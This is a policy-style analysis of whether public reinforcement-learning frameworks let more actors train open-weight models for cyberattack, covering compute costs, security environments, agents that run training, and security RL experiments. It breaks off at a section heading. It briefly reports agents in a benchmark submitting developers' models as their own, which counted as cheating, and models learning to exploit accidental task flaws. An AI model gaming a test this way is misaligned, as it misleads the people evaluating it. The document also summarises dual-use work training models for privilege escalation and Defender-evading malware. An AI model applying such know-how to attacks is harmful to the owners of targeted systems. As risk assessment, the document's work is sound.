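Pan read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. Four reports name one of the seven frameworks: slime for GLM-4.5, AReaL in two reports on the Ling and Ring models, and NeMo RL for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A fifth model, Llama-Nemotron, was trained with NeMo RL's predecessor. Seven more models were trained with in-house systems, and the remaining report doesn't identify the system used. The sample includes only reports that mention RL in the title or summary, so it leaves out some important models, such as Qwen3.

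In all five cases where a developer used public software, that developer or a close partner had written it. Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 with slime, Ant Group trained Ling and Ring with AReaL, and NVIDIA trained the Nemotron models with its own tools. These models show that the software works at a very large scale, but their developers were not newcomers who got started because the software was free.

Z.ai has continued to use slime for its later models. In *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, the company reports that the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. Although the comparison is Z.ai's own, it shows that a framework anyone can download has helped train a model close to the leading closed ones.

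DeepSWE is the best-known result from a university. Tan, Luo and colleagues trained this 32-billion-parameter software engineering model with rLLM and released it in July 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs real faults in open-source software, DeepSWE solved 42.2% of the problems in a single attempt and 59.0% with extra computing at the time of use. The team wrote rLLM but used verl, which was already public, for the training itself. It also had computing support from Together AI and included Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Anyscale, the company behind Ray. Such a group could probably have written the training software too, but that would have taken time away from the model.

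Developers training at the largest scale still often write their own systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the developer's own system, which could use up to 1,920 chips for training and 8,576 for generation, and which processed more than 80 million rollouts. The model scored 81.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Its advantage over DeepSWE cannot be attributed to the software, because the model also came more than a year later and used far more computing.

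Two projects from August 2026 combined public tools with their own software. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained with NVIDIA's NeMo RL framework and its library of environments. The developer had already built its own pretraining software and wrote a new component to connect it to NeMo RL. Otherwise it would have had to write a second version of the model and risk small differences between the two. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) used a modified copy of NeMo RL, to which the team added support for an unusual type of layer in Qwen3.6 and its own program for launching runs. The public framework saved both projects a great deal of work, but the remaining work required people who understood distributed training.

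Clear newcomers to RL have mostly succeeded at narrower tasks. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, used Prime Intellect's Lab to train a 35-billion-parameter model that finds information in spreadsheets. Prime Intellect says the model was 4% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 at this task and 27% faster. Both figures come from a company advertising its own service. Prime Intellect's engineers may also have helped, since Ramp's co-chief executive says Ramp "worked with" Prime Intellect on the training. Even so, a business outside AI development got a useful model without building its own RL system.

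The first premise therefore holds. Public frameworks provide most of the engineering. People training a small or medium-sized model, or a LoRA add-on to a large one, have little left to do, and users of hosted services have even less. Teams that train very large models or use new designs still have to write and adapt substantial parts, but they can start from software already used to train models of that size.

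## What training still costs once the software is free

Anyone who downloads a free framework still needs chips, a starting model, training environments, and someone who can tell when a run is going wrong. These requirements count against the argument's second premise, that engineering was what kept people out.

### Chips and the starting model

Small experiments are cheap. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can train other models, assumes that an H100 chip rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* includes a free recipe for RL on programming problems that needs two chips, one to generate attempts and one to train. At that price, running both for four days would cost $480 to $580.

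The compute needed rises quickly with the size of the model and the number of runs. In *LLMZero* (2026), a study of AI agents that adjust the settings of RL runs, one agent used 488 to 709 chip-hours on each task, enough for six to nine rounds of training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a run of 100,000 chip-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters and another of 50,000 on a larger mixture-of-experts model.

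Each rent in this table is the number of hours multiplied by the price above. This assumes every chip costs as much as an H100, which is certain only for the first row.

| Training | Chip-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the test by Rank and colleagues | Up to 10 | Up to $30 |
| One task for the agent in *LLMZero* | 488–709 | $1,200–2,100 |
| Long run on the mixture-of-experts model | 50,000 | $125,000–150,000 |
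| Long run on the 8-billion-parameter model | 100,000 | $250,000–300,000 |
| The whole scaling study | Over 400,000 | Over $1 million |

The scaling study used more than half of its computing for experiments other than the two long runs, many of which compared training methods. Other teams can read which methods worked without repeating the comparisons.

The study also found a regular relationship between computing and results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives it as:

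r_C = r_0 + (A − r_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here r_C is the model's average score after C units of compute, r_0 is its starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B controls how quickly the gains arrive.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, B is 1, and C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical of the formula. The model scores 40% after 10,000 chip-hours and 56% after 90,000. At $3 per chip-hour, the first $30,000 buys 20 percentage points and the next $240,000 buys 16. A team with a small budget can therefore get much of the benefit of a large run, provided its method and starting model have a high enough ceiling.

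The starting model greatly affects that ceiling. According to the survey, the mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. If that ratio applies to the full 100,000-hour run, choosing the better starting model would cut the rent from at least $250,000 to around $50,000 or less. The person doing the RL gets this saving for free because another company has already paid for the pretraining, so a free model can easily be worth more to them than a free framework.

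An open-weight model often also comes with its developer's own post-training (work done after pretraining, such as supervised fine-tuning and RL). In the test by Rank and colleagues, small models averaged 7.5% straight from pretraining, while their developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Some of the agents in the test downloaded the post-trained version and submitted it as their own. The rules treated this as cheating, but the post-trained version is the sensible starting point for anyone who just wants a good model.

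The same number of attempts would probably cost more in security work than in the scaling study, which measured its models' progress partly on AIME, a school mathematics competition where an attempt consists only of text. An agent working on a computer system has to wait for programs to run and needs a sandbox for each attempt.

### How low-rank adapters reduce the cost

LoRA, the technique of training a small add-on instead of the whole model, makes it possible to work on larger models with fewer chips. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

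W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training adjusts only the 65,536 numbers in B and A, or 0.4% as many as W contains.

LoRA mainly saves memory. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes for each parameter it adjusts, because the software stores the parameter, the direction in which to change it, and a record of recent changes. Adjusting every parameter in a model with 8 billion of them would take about 128 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on one H100. LoRA freezes those parameters, so they need only about 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in total, and the adapter adds very little. Both totals exclude the memory for the text being processed, which can be large when attempts are long.

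LoRA does much less to speed up generation, because the full model still has to run to generate every attempt. Generation usually takes most of the time in RL, so LoRA reduces the number of chips a person needs more than it reduces the training time.

In *ai-trains-ai trainer agent (LoRA adapter, step 34)*, the developer Danau5tin describes a rank-8 LoRA adapter for a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model. Danau5tin trained the adapter by RL through the hosted service Tinker, and did not have to own or manage the chips that held the large model.

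### Environments for security training

Security tasks are harder to turn into training environments than mathematics problems. A realistic environment needs a working copy of a vulnerable system that the framework can restore for every attempt. It also needs a scoring program that distinguishes the intended result from an accident or a shortcut.

Even expert builders find the scoring difficult. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning Environments for Autonomous Cybersecurity Testing* (2026) summarises a talk by David Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon University professor and Bugcrowd's chief AI and science officer. His main example is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a $60 million contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Specialists prepared its problems by hand, but half the problems contained flaws they did not know about. A later competition, AIxCC, turned up 18 unintended bugs.

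An accidental flaw in a task is an inconvenience in a contest, but it can spoil RL training, because a model that finds an easy accidental flaw may get the same score as one that finds the difficult flaw the task was meant to teach. The model then learns to look for easy flaws, and the problem is hard to notice because its score keeps rising. A framework will run a faulty task as efficiently as a good one, so whoever builds the environments has to catch this.

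Bugcrowd claims that the range it began selling in May 2026 contains hundreds of thousands of security environments, all derived from open-source software. It also says that leading developers of language models already use these environments. ZenML reports that up to 10,000 new ones become available each month. These numbers come from Bugcrowd and one of its executives, and even a large collection could contain many tasks that are too easy, too similar to one another or badly scored.

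Bugcrowd's intended customers are language model developers and advanced research teams, which already have training software. If they are paying for environments, then good tasks were scarce even for organisations that faced no engineering barrier. The sale also lets customers buy the result of years of work, but only if Bugcrowd accepts them. Its announcement doesn't include a price or describe how the company checks who its customers are.

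AI agents may make some environments much cheaper to build. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, had agents search research papers and an evaluation platform for usable datasets, then install the software needed to score them. Of the 547 candidates, 315 ran successfully. The team kept 281 after removing tasks that had unreliable scores or did not distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

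The automation is impressive, but it mostly recovered tests that other researchers had already designed. The team also discarded tasks that needed specialised infrastructure, which a realistic network or a complicated vulnerable program would often need. Cheap environments will therefore probably arrive later in security than in mathematics or question answering.

### Can AI agents replace skilled people?

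Coding agents can now attempt much of the work that frameworks don't automate, such as choosing the data and working out why a run failed. That might lower the skill barrier more than the frameworks did.

Rank and colleagues designed the best-known test of this. They gave an agent a small pretrained model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one H100, internet access and ten hours to improve the model's score on one of seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, programming, science, tool use, health advice and creative writing. The agent received a program for measuring the score but no training code or data, and could choose any method. Another model checked for cheating, and if the agent had cheated, the run received the untrained model's score.

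In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a model from Google's Gemma family to write short programs. Its first attempt ran out of time, so it cut the training data from about 200,000 examples to 20,000. It then fixed a missing-file error that had stopped the test from running. The Gemma model's score rose from zero to 37.3% in a little over nine hours. Using Claude would have cost $4.62, and the H100 GPU time less than $30.

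The best agent in March 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the tests, three times the untrained models' 7.5% but less than half the average of the developers' finished versions. The gain over the untrained models is smaller than it appears, because those models often failed by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few examples raised their average to 18.1% without any training.

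Agents did best on narrow tasks with clear scoring. One trained a Gemma model to 89% on a test of tool use, where Google's own version scored 67%. The agent could ignore everything except the test, while Google had to make a model good at many things. Someone training a model for a single purpose would have the same advantage.

Scores have since risen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol working in the company's Codex software.

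*TrainExplorer* reached 39.0% with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which scored 31.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding software. The difference came from how the new system organised the work. It gave its agents a searchable library of more than 300 papers on training and made them change one part of the process at a time, so they could see the effect of each change. Systems like this may soon package much of the know-how that Verma had to piece together from scattered papers.

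The agent need not be a large model either. Gao and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model to run post-training by imitating 324 successful sessions recorded from stronger models. Its average on the same test rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. GPT-5.5 scored 27.8% under the team's conditions, but the team ran it at a medium reasoning setting, so the comparison slightly favors the smaller model. Before this training, the smaller model completed at least one training run in 15 of 28 cases, and afterwards it did so in all 28. The team released its code and data, and a person with suitable chips could run such an agent without an account at any AI company.

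The agents are much weaker at deciding what to try. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,338 recorded runs from the test by Rank and colleagues. In about a third of the runs, the agent never started training. When agents did train a model more than once, they changed their basic strategy between consecutive experiments only 2.1% of the time. Otherwise they adjusted settings, even on the hardest mathematics problems, where scores stayed close to zero.

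Lim and colleagues then gave an agent a journal, a library of training advice and a second agent to review its work. The agent's results improved a great deal, but it still adopted none of the 21 suggestions that involved a different strategy, while adopting all 22 about carrying out its existing plan. On one task, the reviewer repeatedly recommended RL, and the agent wrote the RL program but never ran it. When a person told the agent once to switch strategy, its final score was up to 17 points higher than when it continued alone.

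As the unused RL program illustrates, the agents usually chose supervised fine-tuning, so most of this evidence shows fairly little about whether they can manage RL. All the target models were also small, and every agent received a working scoring program, which is one of the hardest things to produce for a security task.

Danau5tin's project deals with these omissions more directly. Its agent writes a complete RL job for the prime-rl framework, including the environment, scoring, data and settings, and a separate hidden test measures whether the job improved a small model. The agent got better at this over about 1,750 jobs, and its average reward on a type of task it had not practised rose from 0.399 to 0.545. Danau5tin warns that each figure comes from only ten attempts, and the reward later fell back to 0.49. An agent can therefore do the whole job for very small models, but it is not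 yet clear how reliably.

Agents that manage longer RL runs also cost more. The agent in *LLMZero*, which used Claude Opus 4.6, started training runs, monitored them and recommended changes. Using the model cost between $635 and $1,146 per task. Including the cost of chips, the total would be roughly $1,900 to $3,300, which is still far less than an engineer's monthly salary in most rich countries.

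Researchers are beginning to treat running the training as solved and to test what remains. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), Tinker runs the training and the agent only has to improve the data. A novice with a good agent and a hosted service can now get through steps that would have stopped them two years ago, though they would gain even more from an hour with someone who knows when to abandon a failing approach.

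### A worked budget

The value of a free framework depends on what else a project has to pay for. Imagine a small company that wants to train a medium-sized open-weight model to handle insurance documents. Apart from the rental price, every number below is an assumption:

- The final run uses 32 chips for ten days, or 7,680 chip-hours, at $3 an hour.
- Trial runs and failures use twice as much computing as the final run.
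- An engineer costs $20,000 a month, including taxes and overheads.
- Building the environments takes six months of one engineer's time, and preparing and supervising the training takes three.
- Installing and adapting a free framework takes one month. Writing comparable software takes twelve.

| Item | With a free framework | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $69,000 | $69,000 |
| Environments and scoring | $120,000 | $120,000 |
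| Preparing and supervising the training | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Training software | $20,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | $269,000 | $489,000 |

The framework saves this company $220,000, or 45% of the cost. It also saves most of a year, which may matter more. But the company still has to spend $269,000, and environments are now the largest expense.

The result depends most on the estimate for writing the software. If an engineer working with a coding agent could produce an adequate replacement in two months instead of twelve, the framework would save only $20,000. Two months is plausible for a simple system on one machine, but less plausible for a large mixture-of-experts model spread over hundreds of chips, where small errors in moving parameters or recording probabilities can ruin the training without causing a crash.

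The framework saves a smaller share of the budget on larger runs. If the final run took 100,000 chip-hours and the other assumptions stayed the same, chips would cost $900,000, and the framework would save 17% of the total. But the larger run would also need better software, so the saving would probably be between 17% and 45%.

A hobbyist who rents two chips for four days and uses ready-made tasks spends less than $600. Without free software, the same project would require weeks or months of unpaid programming, and most people would never start.

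### What different actors can reach

An individual with a few thousand dollars can train a small model or a LoRA adapter for a larger one, and many such people were previously held back by the lack of a framework or hosted service. They are still limited by the environments available to them. Someone who cannot build a realistic security task will end up training on public exercises, and for the reasons given earlier, improvement on those is weak evidence that a model can attack real systems.

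The second premise fits university groups and small firms best. They have people who understand machine learning, and they can often raise the few hundred thousand dollars in the budget above, but an extra year of engineering would rule out many of their projects. Most of these groups have legitimate purposes, and a few work on security.

A well-funded criminal group can pay for computing but probably lacks someone with experience in training models. With $1 million, it could rent more than 300,000 chip-hours, three times as many as the long run on the 8-billion-parameter model used. It may also include people who know how to break into systems, which would help in building environments. Coding agents substitute for the missing expert more directly than a framework does, so their progress matters more here than further improvements to the libraries. The group could also try to hire an expert,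 as legitimate companies do.

States and large AI developers can afford all four inputs, and most could write the software themselves, as many developers of large models have done. A public framework might save an intelligence service several months of work, which helps if it is in a hurry, but the engineering would not have stopped it from training a model.

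## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what is there

The third premise is that RL, at a scale these actors can afford, makes a model materially better at attack. Researchers disagree about what RL does to a model, in cyber or any other field. Some think it mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. If so, the starting model would limit what RL could achieve, and whoever publishes the weights would have more influence over what attackers can train than whoever writes the training software. Others think RL can give a model new abilities, which would make the software more important.

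### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers test this by giving the starting model and the trained model many attempts at each task. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that a model with success rate p succeeds at least once in k independent attempts. The formula is the same as for a group of rollouts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 5%, a single attempt usually fails, but 100 attempts include at least one success about 99.4% of the time. If RL raises p to 50%, the model succeeds ten times as often on a single attempt, but its success rate over 100 attempts barely changes. But if p starts at zero, training that gets the model to succeed even occasionally also raises pass@k at large k.

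Over a set of tasks, pass@k is the average of these chances, and training can raise it at small k while lowering it at large k. For example, a starting model might solve each of ten tasks 5% of the time. After training, it solves eight of them 60% of the time and never solves the other two. Its score on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 48%. With 100 attempts at each task, though, the starting model solves nearly all ten and the trained model only eight, so the two pass@k curves cross somewhere between 1 and 100 attempts.

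### Evidence that the starting model sets the ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models up to 1,024 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. The mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the programming models included DeepCoder. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts.

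The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it at intervals on 821 difficult mathematics problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled the single-attempt score and lowered pass@256 by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised the single-attempt score by about three points and lowered pass@256 by more than four.

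A model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

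Two other findings suggest that the training tool matters less than the model. The team compared six RL methods and found little difference between them. With every method, the trained model's score on a single attempt was more than 40 points below the starting model's score with 256 attempts. But a model trained to imitate worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation, beat its starting model at every number of attempts. It gained its new ability from a stronger model through supervised fine-tuning, which does not need an RL framework.

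Verma saw a similar trade-off in Qwen3-14B, whose score rose by 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64 attempts. Later work suggests that this pattern is less general than it seemed. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine public models and found statistical support in only one for both a lead with few attempts and a deficit with many. That result lost its statistical support after a correction for the number of models tested. Limits on answer length had also distorted the comparisons, because starting models tend to write longer answers and an answer that is cut off counts as wrong.

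Yang tested models on 1,060 new competition problems with a generous limit on response length. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base models as the number of attempts grew, but Yang did not find good evidence that two with 7 billion did. In a separate experiment, four models trained from the same small model with GRPO all fell behind it at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

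The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the trained model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Hard problems became easier on average, but on 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve, the trained model kept repeating one wrong answer. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that a crossing must occur if training damages performance on the hardest problems in this way. The crossing disappears when a model keeps a good alternative route to the answer on those problems.

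### Longer training and outside help

Researchers at NVIDIA argued in 2025 that RL could do more if it ran longer and covered subjects the starting model knew less well. In a project called ProRL, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps. They kept the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model, but periodically replaced the reference with a newer version of the model so that the model could keep changing.

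Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's result on 3,404 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. Four of ProRL's eight authors took part. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits ProRL's argument about less familiar subjects. An earlier version also kept its lead on three kinds of puzzle at every number of attempts tested.

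The same tests show why the two sides can disagree about one result. On a hard puzzle about colouring the points of a network, the starting model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and the ProRL model in 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both models solved every puzzle. By the pass@k standard, the starting model already had the ability. But for someone who can make only a few attempts, the trained model can solve puzzles that the starting model mostly fails. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model gives nearly every possible text some probability, so whether an ability counts as new always depends on the number of attempts allowed.

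ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted its progress by raising the number of attempts per training problem from 16 to 512. They used verl and 64 H100 chips. Renting the chips would cost about $3,800 to $4,600 a day at the rates assumed earlier. Their result suggests that some apparent limits of RL are limits of particular training runs. It doesn't settle the dispute, since both sides agree that RL can raise average scores.

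*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) confirms that ordinary RL stalls when the starting model never succeeds. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by giving the model extra help before each of three rounds of RL. For each round, they selected 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability and showed it a few worked solutions from a stronger model. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points with this method and fell by an average of 0.5 points with RL alone.

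*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model without worked solutions, on programming problems that the starting model never solved. It first gave credit for each test that a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved less than 1% of the problems, and then it suddenly learned the strategy and solved nearly all of them. This is the clearest case here of RL producing an ability that the starting model did not show.

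Reinforcement learning can extend what a model does, but the clearest gains required worked solutions, partial credit or far more attempts, and a framework does not provide these by itself.

### Agents that work in many steps

Most of this evidence concerns problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent that works over many steps has more to learn from RL, such as when to try a different approach.

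In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a collection of texts. Some questions required a chain of searches, such as finding a film's director and then looking up that person's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, the starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions and the RL-trained model solved 81. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions reduced the number to 73. In mathematics, which the training did not include, both the starting model and the RL-trained model solved 84 of 100. The gain on chained searches contrasts with results on single-answer tasks, but a net gain of four questions with one small model is weak evidence that RL adds ability.

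*KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in agents that search for and combine information. The trained agent did better with two attempts than its starting model did with 16. Sixteen attempts are too few to rule out the starting model catching up with more, because some of the crossings above appeared only after hundreds of attempts.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such gains in tasks that included programming, database queries and a game about crossing a frozen lake. RL raised pass@k but did not make the agents better at choosing individual actions. When the original and RL-trained models faced the same situation, the trained one chose the better action only 47% of the time in programming and 43% in the game.

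The pattern reversed after a mistake. When the researchers inserted a wrong action and let both models continue, the trained model chose the better next action about two-thirds of the time and completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, against 22.9% for the starting model. The advantage also depended on having enough turns. With eight attempts and the full ten turns, RL raised a 4-billion-parameter model's programming score from 48.3% to 59.0%, but with about a quarter of the turns, the trained model scored 29.2%, below the starting model's 34.0%.

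Zhu and colleagues offer an explanation that partly reconciles the two views. The starting model is fairly likely to take each of the trained agent's actions, but very unlikely to produce the whole successful sequence. RL can therefore combine familiar actions into a sequence that the starting model would almost never complete.

### When reliability is enough

Even if RL added only reliability, that could matter a great deal in a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and one failure ends it. A model that completes each step 60% of the time finishes the task about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10), while a model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes it about 35% of the time. The first model would need roughly 70 attempts to have the same chance of finishing at least once as the second has in a single attempt.

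Recovering from mistakes can produce a similar improvement. If the weaker model notices each failure and can repeat the step once, its chance of completing a step rises from 60% to 84%, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 0.6% to about 17%. With two repeats, its chance of finishing is about 52%, even though its success rate on a single try is still 60%. These figures assume that every try is independent and that the task is still recoverable after a failure.

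The gain is much smaller where a program can check each step and retries take little computing and go unnoticed. With unlimited retries of each step, the 60% model needs about 17 tries on average to complete all ten steps, and the 90% model needs about 11, so RL only saves some computing. A person searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer may be close to this situation, because nobody sees the failures and the search can start again. Reliability is worth most to an attacker on a defended network, where a failed attempt may alert someone, crash the target or close off the route, so 70 attempts may not be possible.

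If a starting model matches a trained one after 1,000 attempts, that pass@k result is a meaningful ceiling for offline work with automatic checking. It is of little use for predicting performance in an intrusion where only the first few attempts count.

### What carries over to security work

The math behind pass@k applies to any task with a pass-or-fail score, including security exercises, and so does reinforcement learning's dependence on occasional success. The programming results are also relevant, since finding and exploiting a software flaw requires understanding code. The agent studies are closer to a network intrusion than the studies of math problems are, because an intrusion is also long work in which mistakes are common.

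However, the studies by Yue, Wu, Zhai and Zhu and their colleagues did not include security tasks, and RL's effect on them could be larger or smaller. Developers have trained their models heavily on mathematics and programming. If a starting model has had less practice in security, RL may have more to add, as ProRL's gains outside mathematics suggest, but the model may also succeed too rarely to learn from RL. Most of the models studied were also small, and a large open-weight model starts with much more ability that RL could bring out.

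Refusals can also distort pass@k in security, though they rarely arise in mathematics. If RL trains a model to comply with requests it used to always decline, pass@k rises at every k, just as it would if the model had learned a new skill. A fair comparison in security therefore has to remove the starting model's refusals before giving both models the same tools, number of turns and number of attempts.

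## Experiments in training open models for security tasks

Researchers have trained open-weight models on security tasks with RL, supervised fine-tuning, or both. Training raised the model's score in nearly all of these experiments, which seems to support the third premise. But most began with a small model that could do very little, and most measured the improvement on exercises.

### Small models trained on exercises

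In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to break weak or misused ciphers. They needed only one A100, an older data-centre chip than the H100. They trained the model on 5,000 program-generated puzzles and set aside another 50 for testing. After about 250 training steps, it solved 88% to 90% of the test puzzles at least once in eight attempts, depending on the training version.

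It is unclear how much training improved the model's score. The paper's introduction gives the untrained model's score as 35%, but the gains in its results tables imply 10%. The most likely explanation is that the untrained model scored 10% on all 50 puzzles and 35% on the easy ones, since the text describes the trained model's scores as results on easy puzzles. In that case, training without hints added 53 points, not 78. The paper's claim that the trained model beat GPT-4.1 and came close to o3 would also be misleading, because those two models were tested on the hard puzzles as well.

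Much of what the model learned was how to run code and format answers, rather than cryptography. At first it often wrote working code and then made up an answer before running it. During training, the share of its programs that ran without errors rose from about 39% to 56%, and the share of answers in the right format rose from about 40% to nearly 80%. Most of this improvement came in the first 50 steps. Success on the training puzzles rose more gradually, from 10% to 30%. Even after training, no version of the model solved more than 24% of the test puzzles in a majority of its attempts.

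The improvement carried over only weakly to other tests. On 120 varied challenges from picoCTF, an educational platform, two versions of the model gained 11 points and reached 18%, while another gained one point. On 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography, the best version improved from about 4% to 19%. If each question has one correct option, random guessing among eight options would be right at least once in eight attempts about 66% of the time. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models mostly failed to give a usable answer, so the gain is weak evidence about their knowledge of cryptography.

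Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Pentest-R1*, attempted something broader. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to do penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They used two H100s, which would cost $5 to $6 an hour at the rates assumed earlier. The model first learned by RL from recorded expert solutions and then by RL in live exercises. The team tested it on AutoPenBench and Cybench, two public sets of security tasks, with three attempts at each task. They also tested versions that had received only part of the training:

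| Training | AutoPenBench tasks solved (of 33) | Cybench tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation of the expert solutions | 1 | 3 |
| RL on the expert solutions only | 3 | 5 |
| RL in live exercises only | 3 | 4 |
| Both kinds of RL | 8 | 6 |

The paper reports these results as percentages, such as a rise from 3.0% to 24.2% on AutoPenBench. That gain of seven tasks out of 33 is unlikely to be luck, but the gain of three out of 40 on Cybench easily could be. Some Cybench tasks also came from the same commercial practice platform as some of the training material, and the paper doesn't describe a check for overlap.

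The trained model solved more AutoPenBench tasks than GPT-4o and matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Cybench. It also used 31% less text on Cybench than the untrained model, which suggests that it worked more efficiently. Still, it failed about three-quarters of the AutoPenBench tasks even with three attempts at each. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to do as well as a much larger one is a real achievement, but the smaller model is not much use to an attacker if the larger one can't do the job either.

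### One skill learned well

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) shows much better what a small specialised model can do. The team trained Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, to perform privilege escalation on Linux, which meant starting from an ordinary user account and gaining full control of the machine. They first trained it to imitate successful attempts by a larger open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and then used RL.

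Each model ran ten times on each of 12 scenarios, with at most 20 rounds per run. In each round, the model responded once and its commands ran.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% |
| After imitation | 79.2% |
| After imitation and RL | 93.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, without this training | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, without this training | 100% |

Imitation provided nearly three-quarters of the improvement. RL then cut the remaining failures by about two-thirds, from 20.8% of runs to 6.7%. This fits the view that RL is good at making occasional success reliable. The trained model was also quick. With only five rounds allowed, it succeeded in 78.3% of runs, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.7.

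This experiment is more careful than most. The team generated its training scenarios separately from the test and checked that none of the test's passwords, file locations or other details had leaked into them. But ten of the 12 test scenarios involved kinds of weakness that the model had practised on. The trained model succeeded in every run of 11 scenarios, but in only two of ten runs of the other, which involved a kind of weakness the team had deliberately kept out of the training. The model had therefore learned to recognise new examples of familiar weaknesses, but it was much less reliable with an unfamiliar one.

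The model also started with an account on the machine, so the test did not measure whether it could break in from outside, choose a target or move through a network. Models can also improve at Linux privilege escalation without training. He and colleagues list an earlier study in which having a model reflect on its progress raised its success rate from 33% to 66%.

The small model's main advantage is its lower running cost. Normann and colleagues estimate that each success costs 83 times less than with Claude Opus 4.7, even after counting failed attempts. At that rate, the savings would cover the cost of training after about 700 successes. Anyone who needed fewer would spend less by paying for Claude, though they would have to send their data to another company and accept its rules. A security firm that checks thousands of clients' machines could benefit from such a model, as could a criminal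 group working on a similar scale.

In an even cheaper demonstration in 2025, a specialist at Outflank, a security company that simulates attacks for its clients, spent about three months and roughly $1,500 using RL to train a small open-weight model to write malware. The malware got past Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a widely used security product, about 8% of the time. This is the strongest evidence that one skilled person can train a model to do one harmful thing. Public RL software clearly helped, since $1,500 would not have paid a programmer to write it. But the specialist already had knowledge of malware and Defender that the software did not provide.

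### Gains from imitation alone

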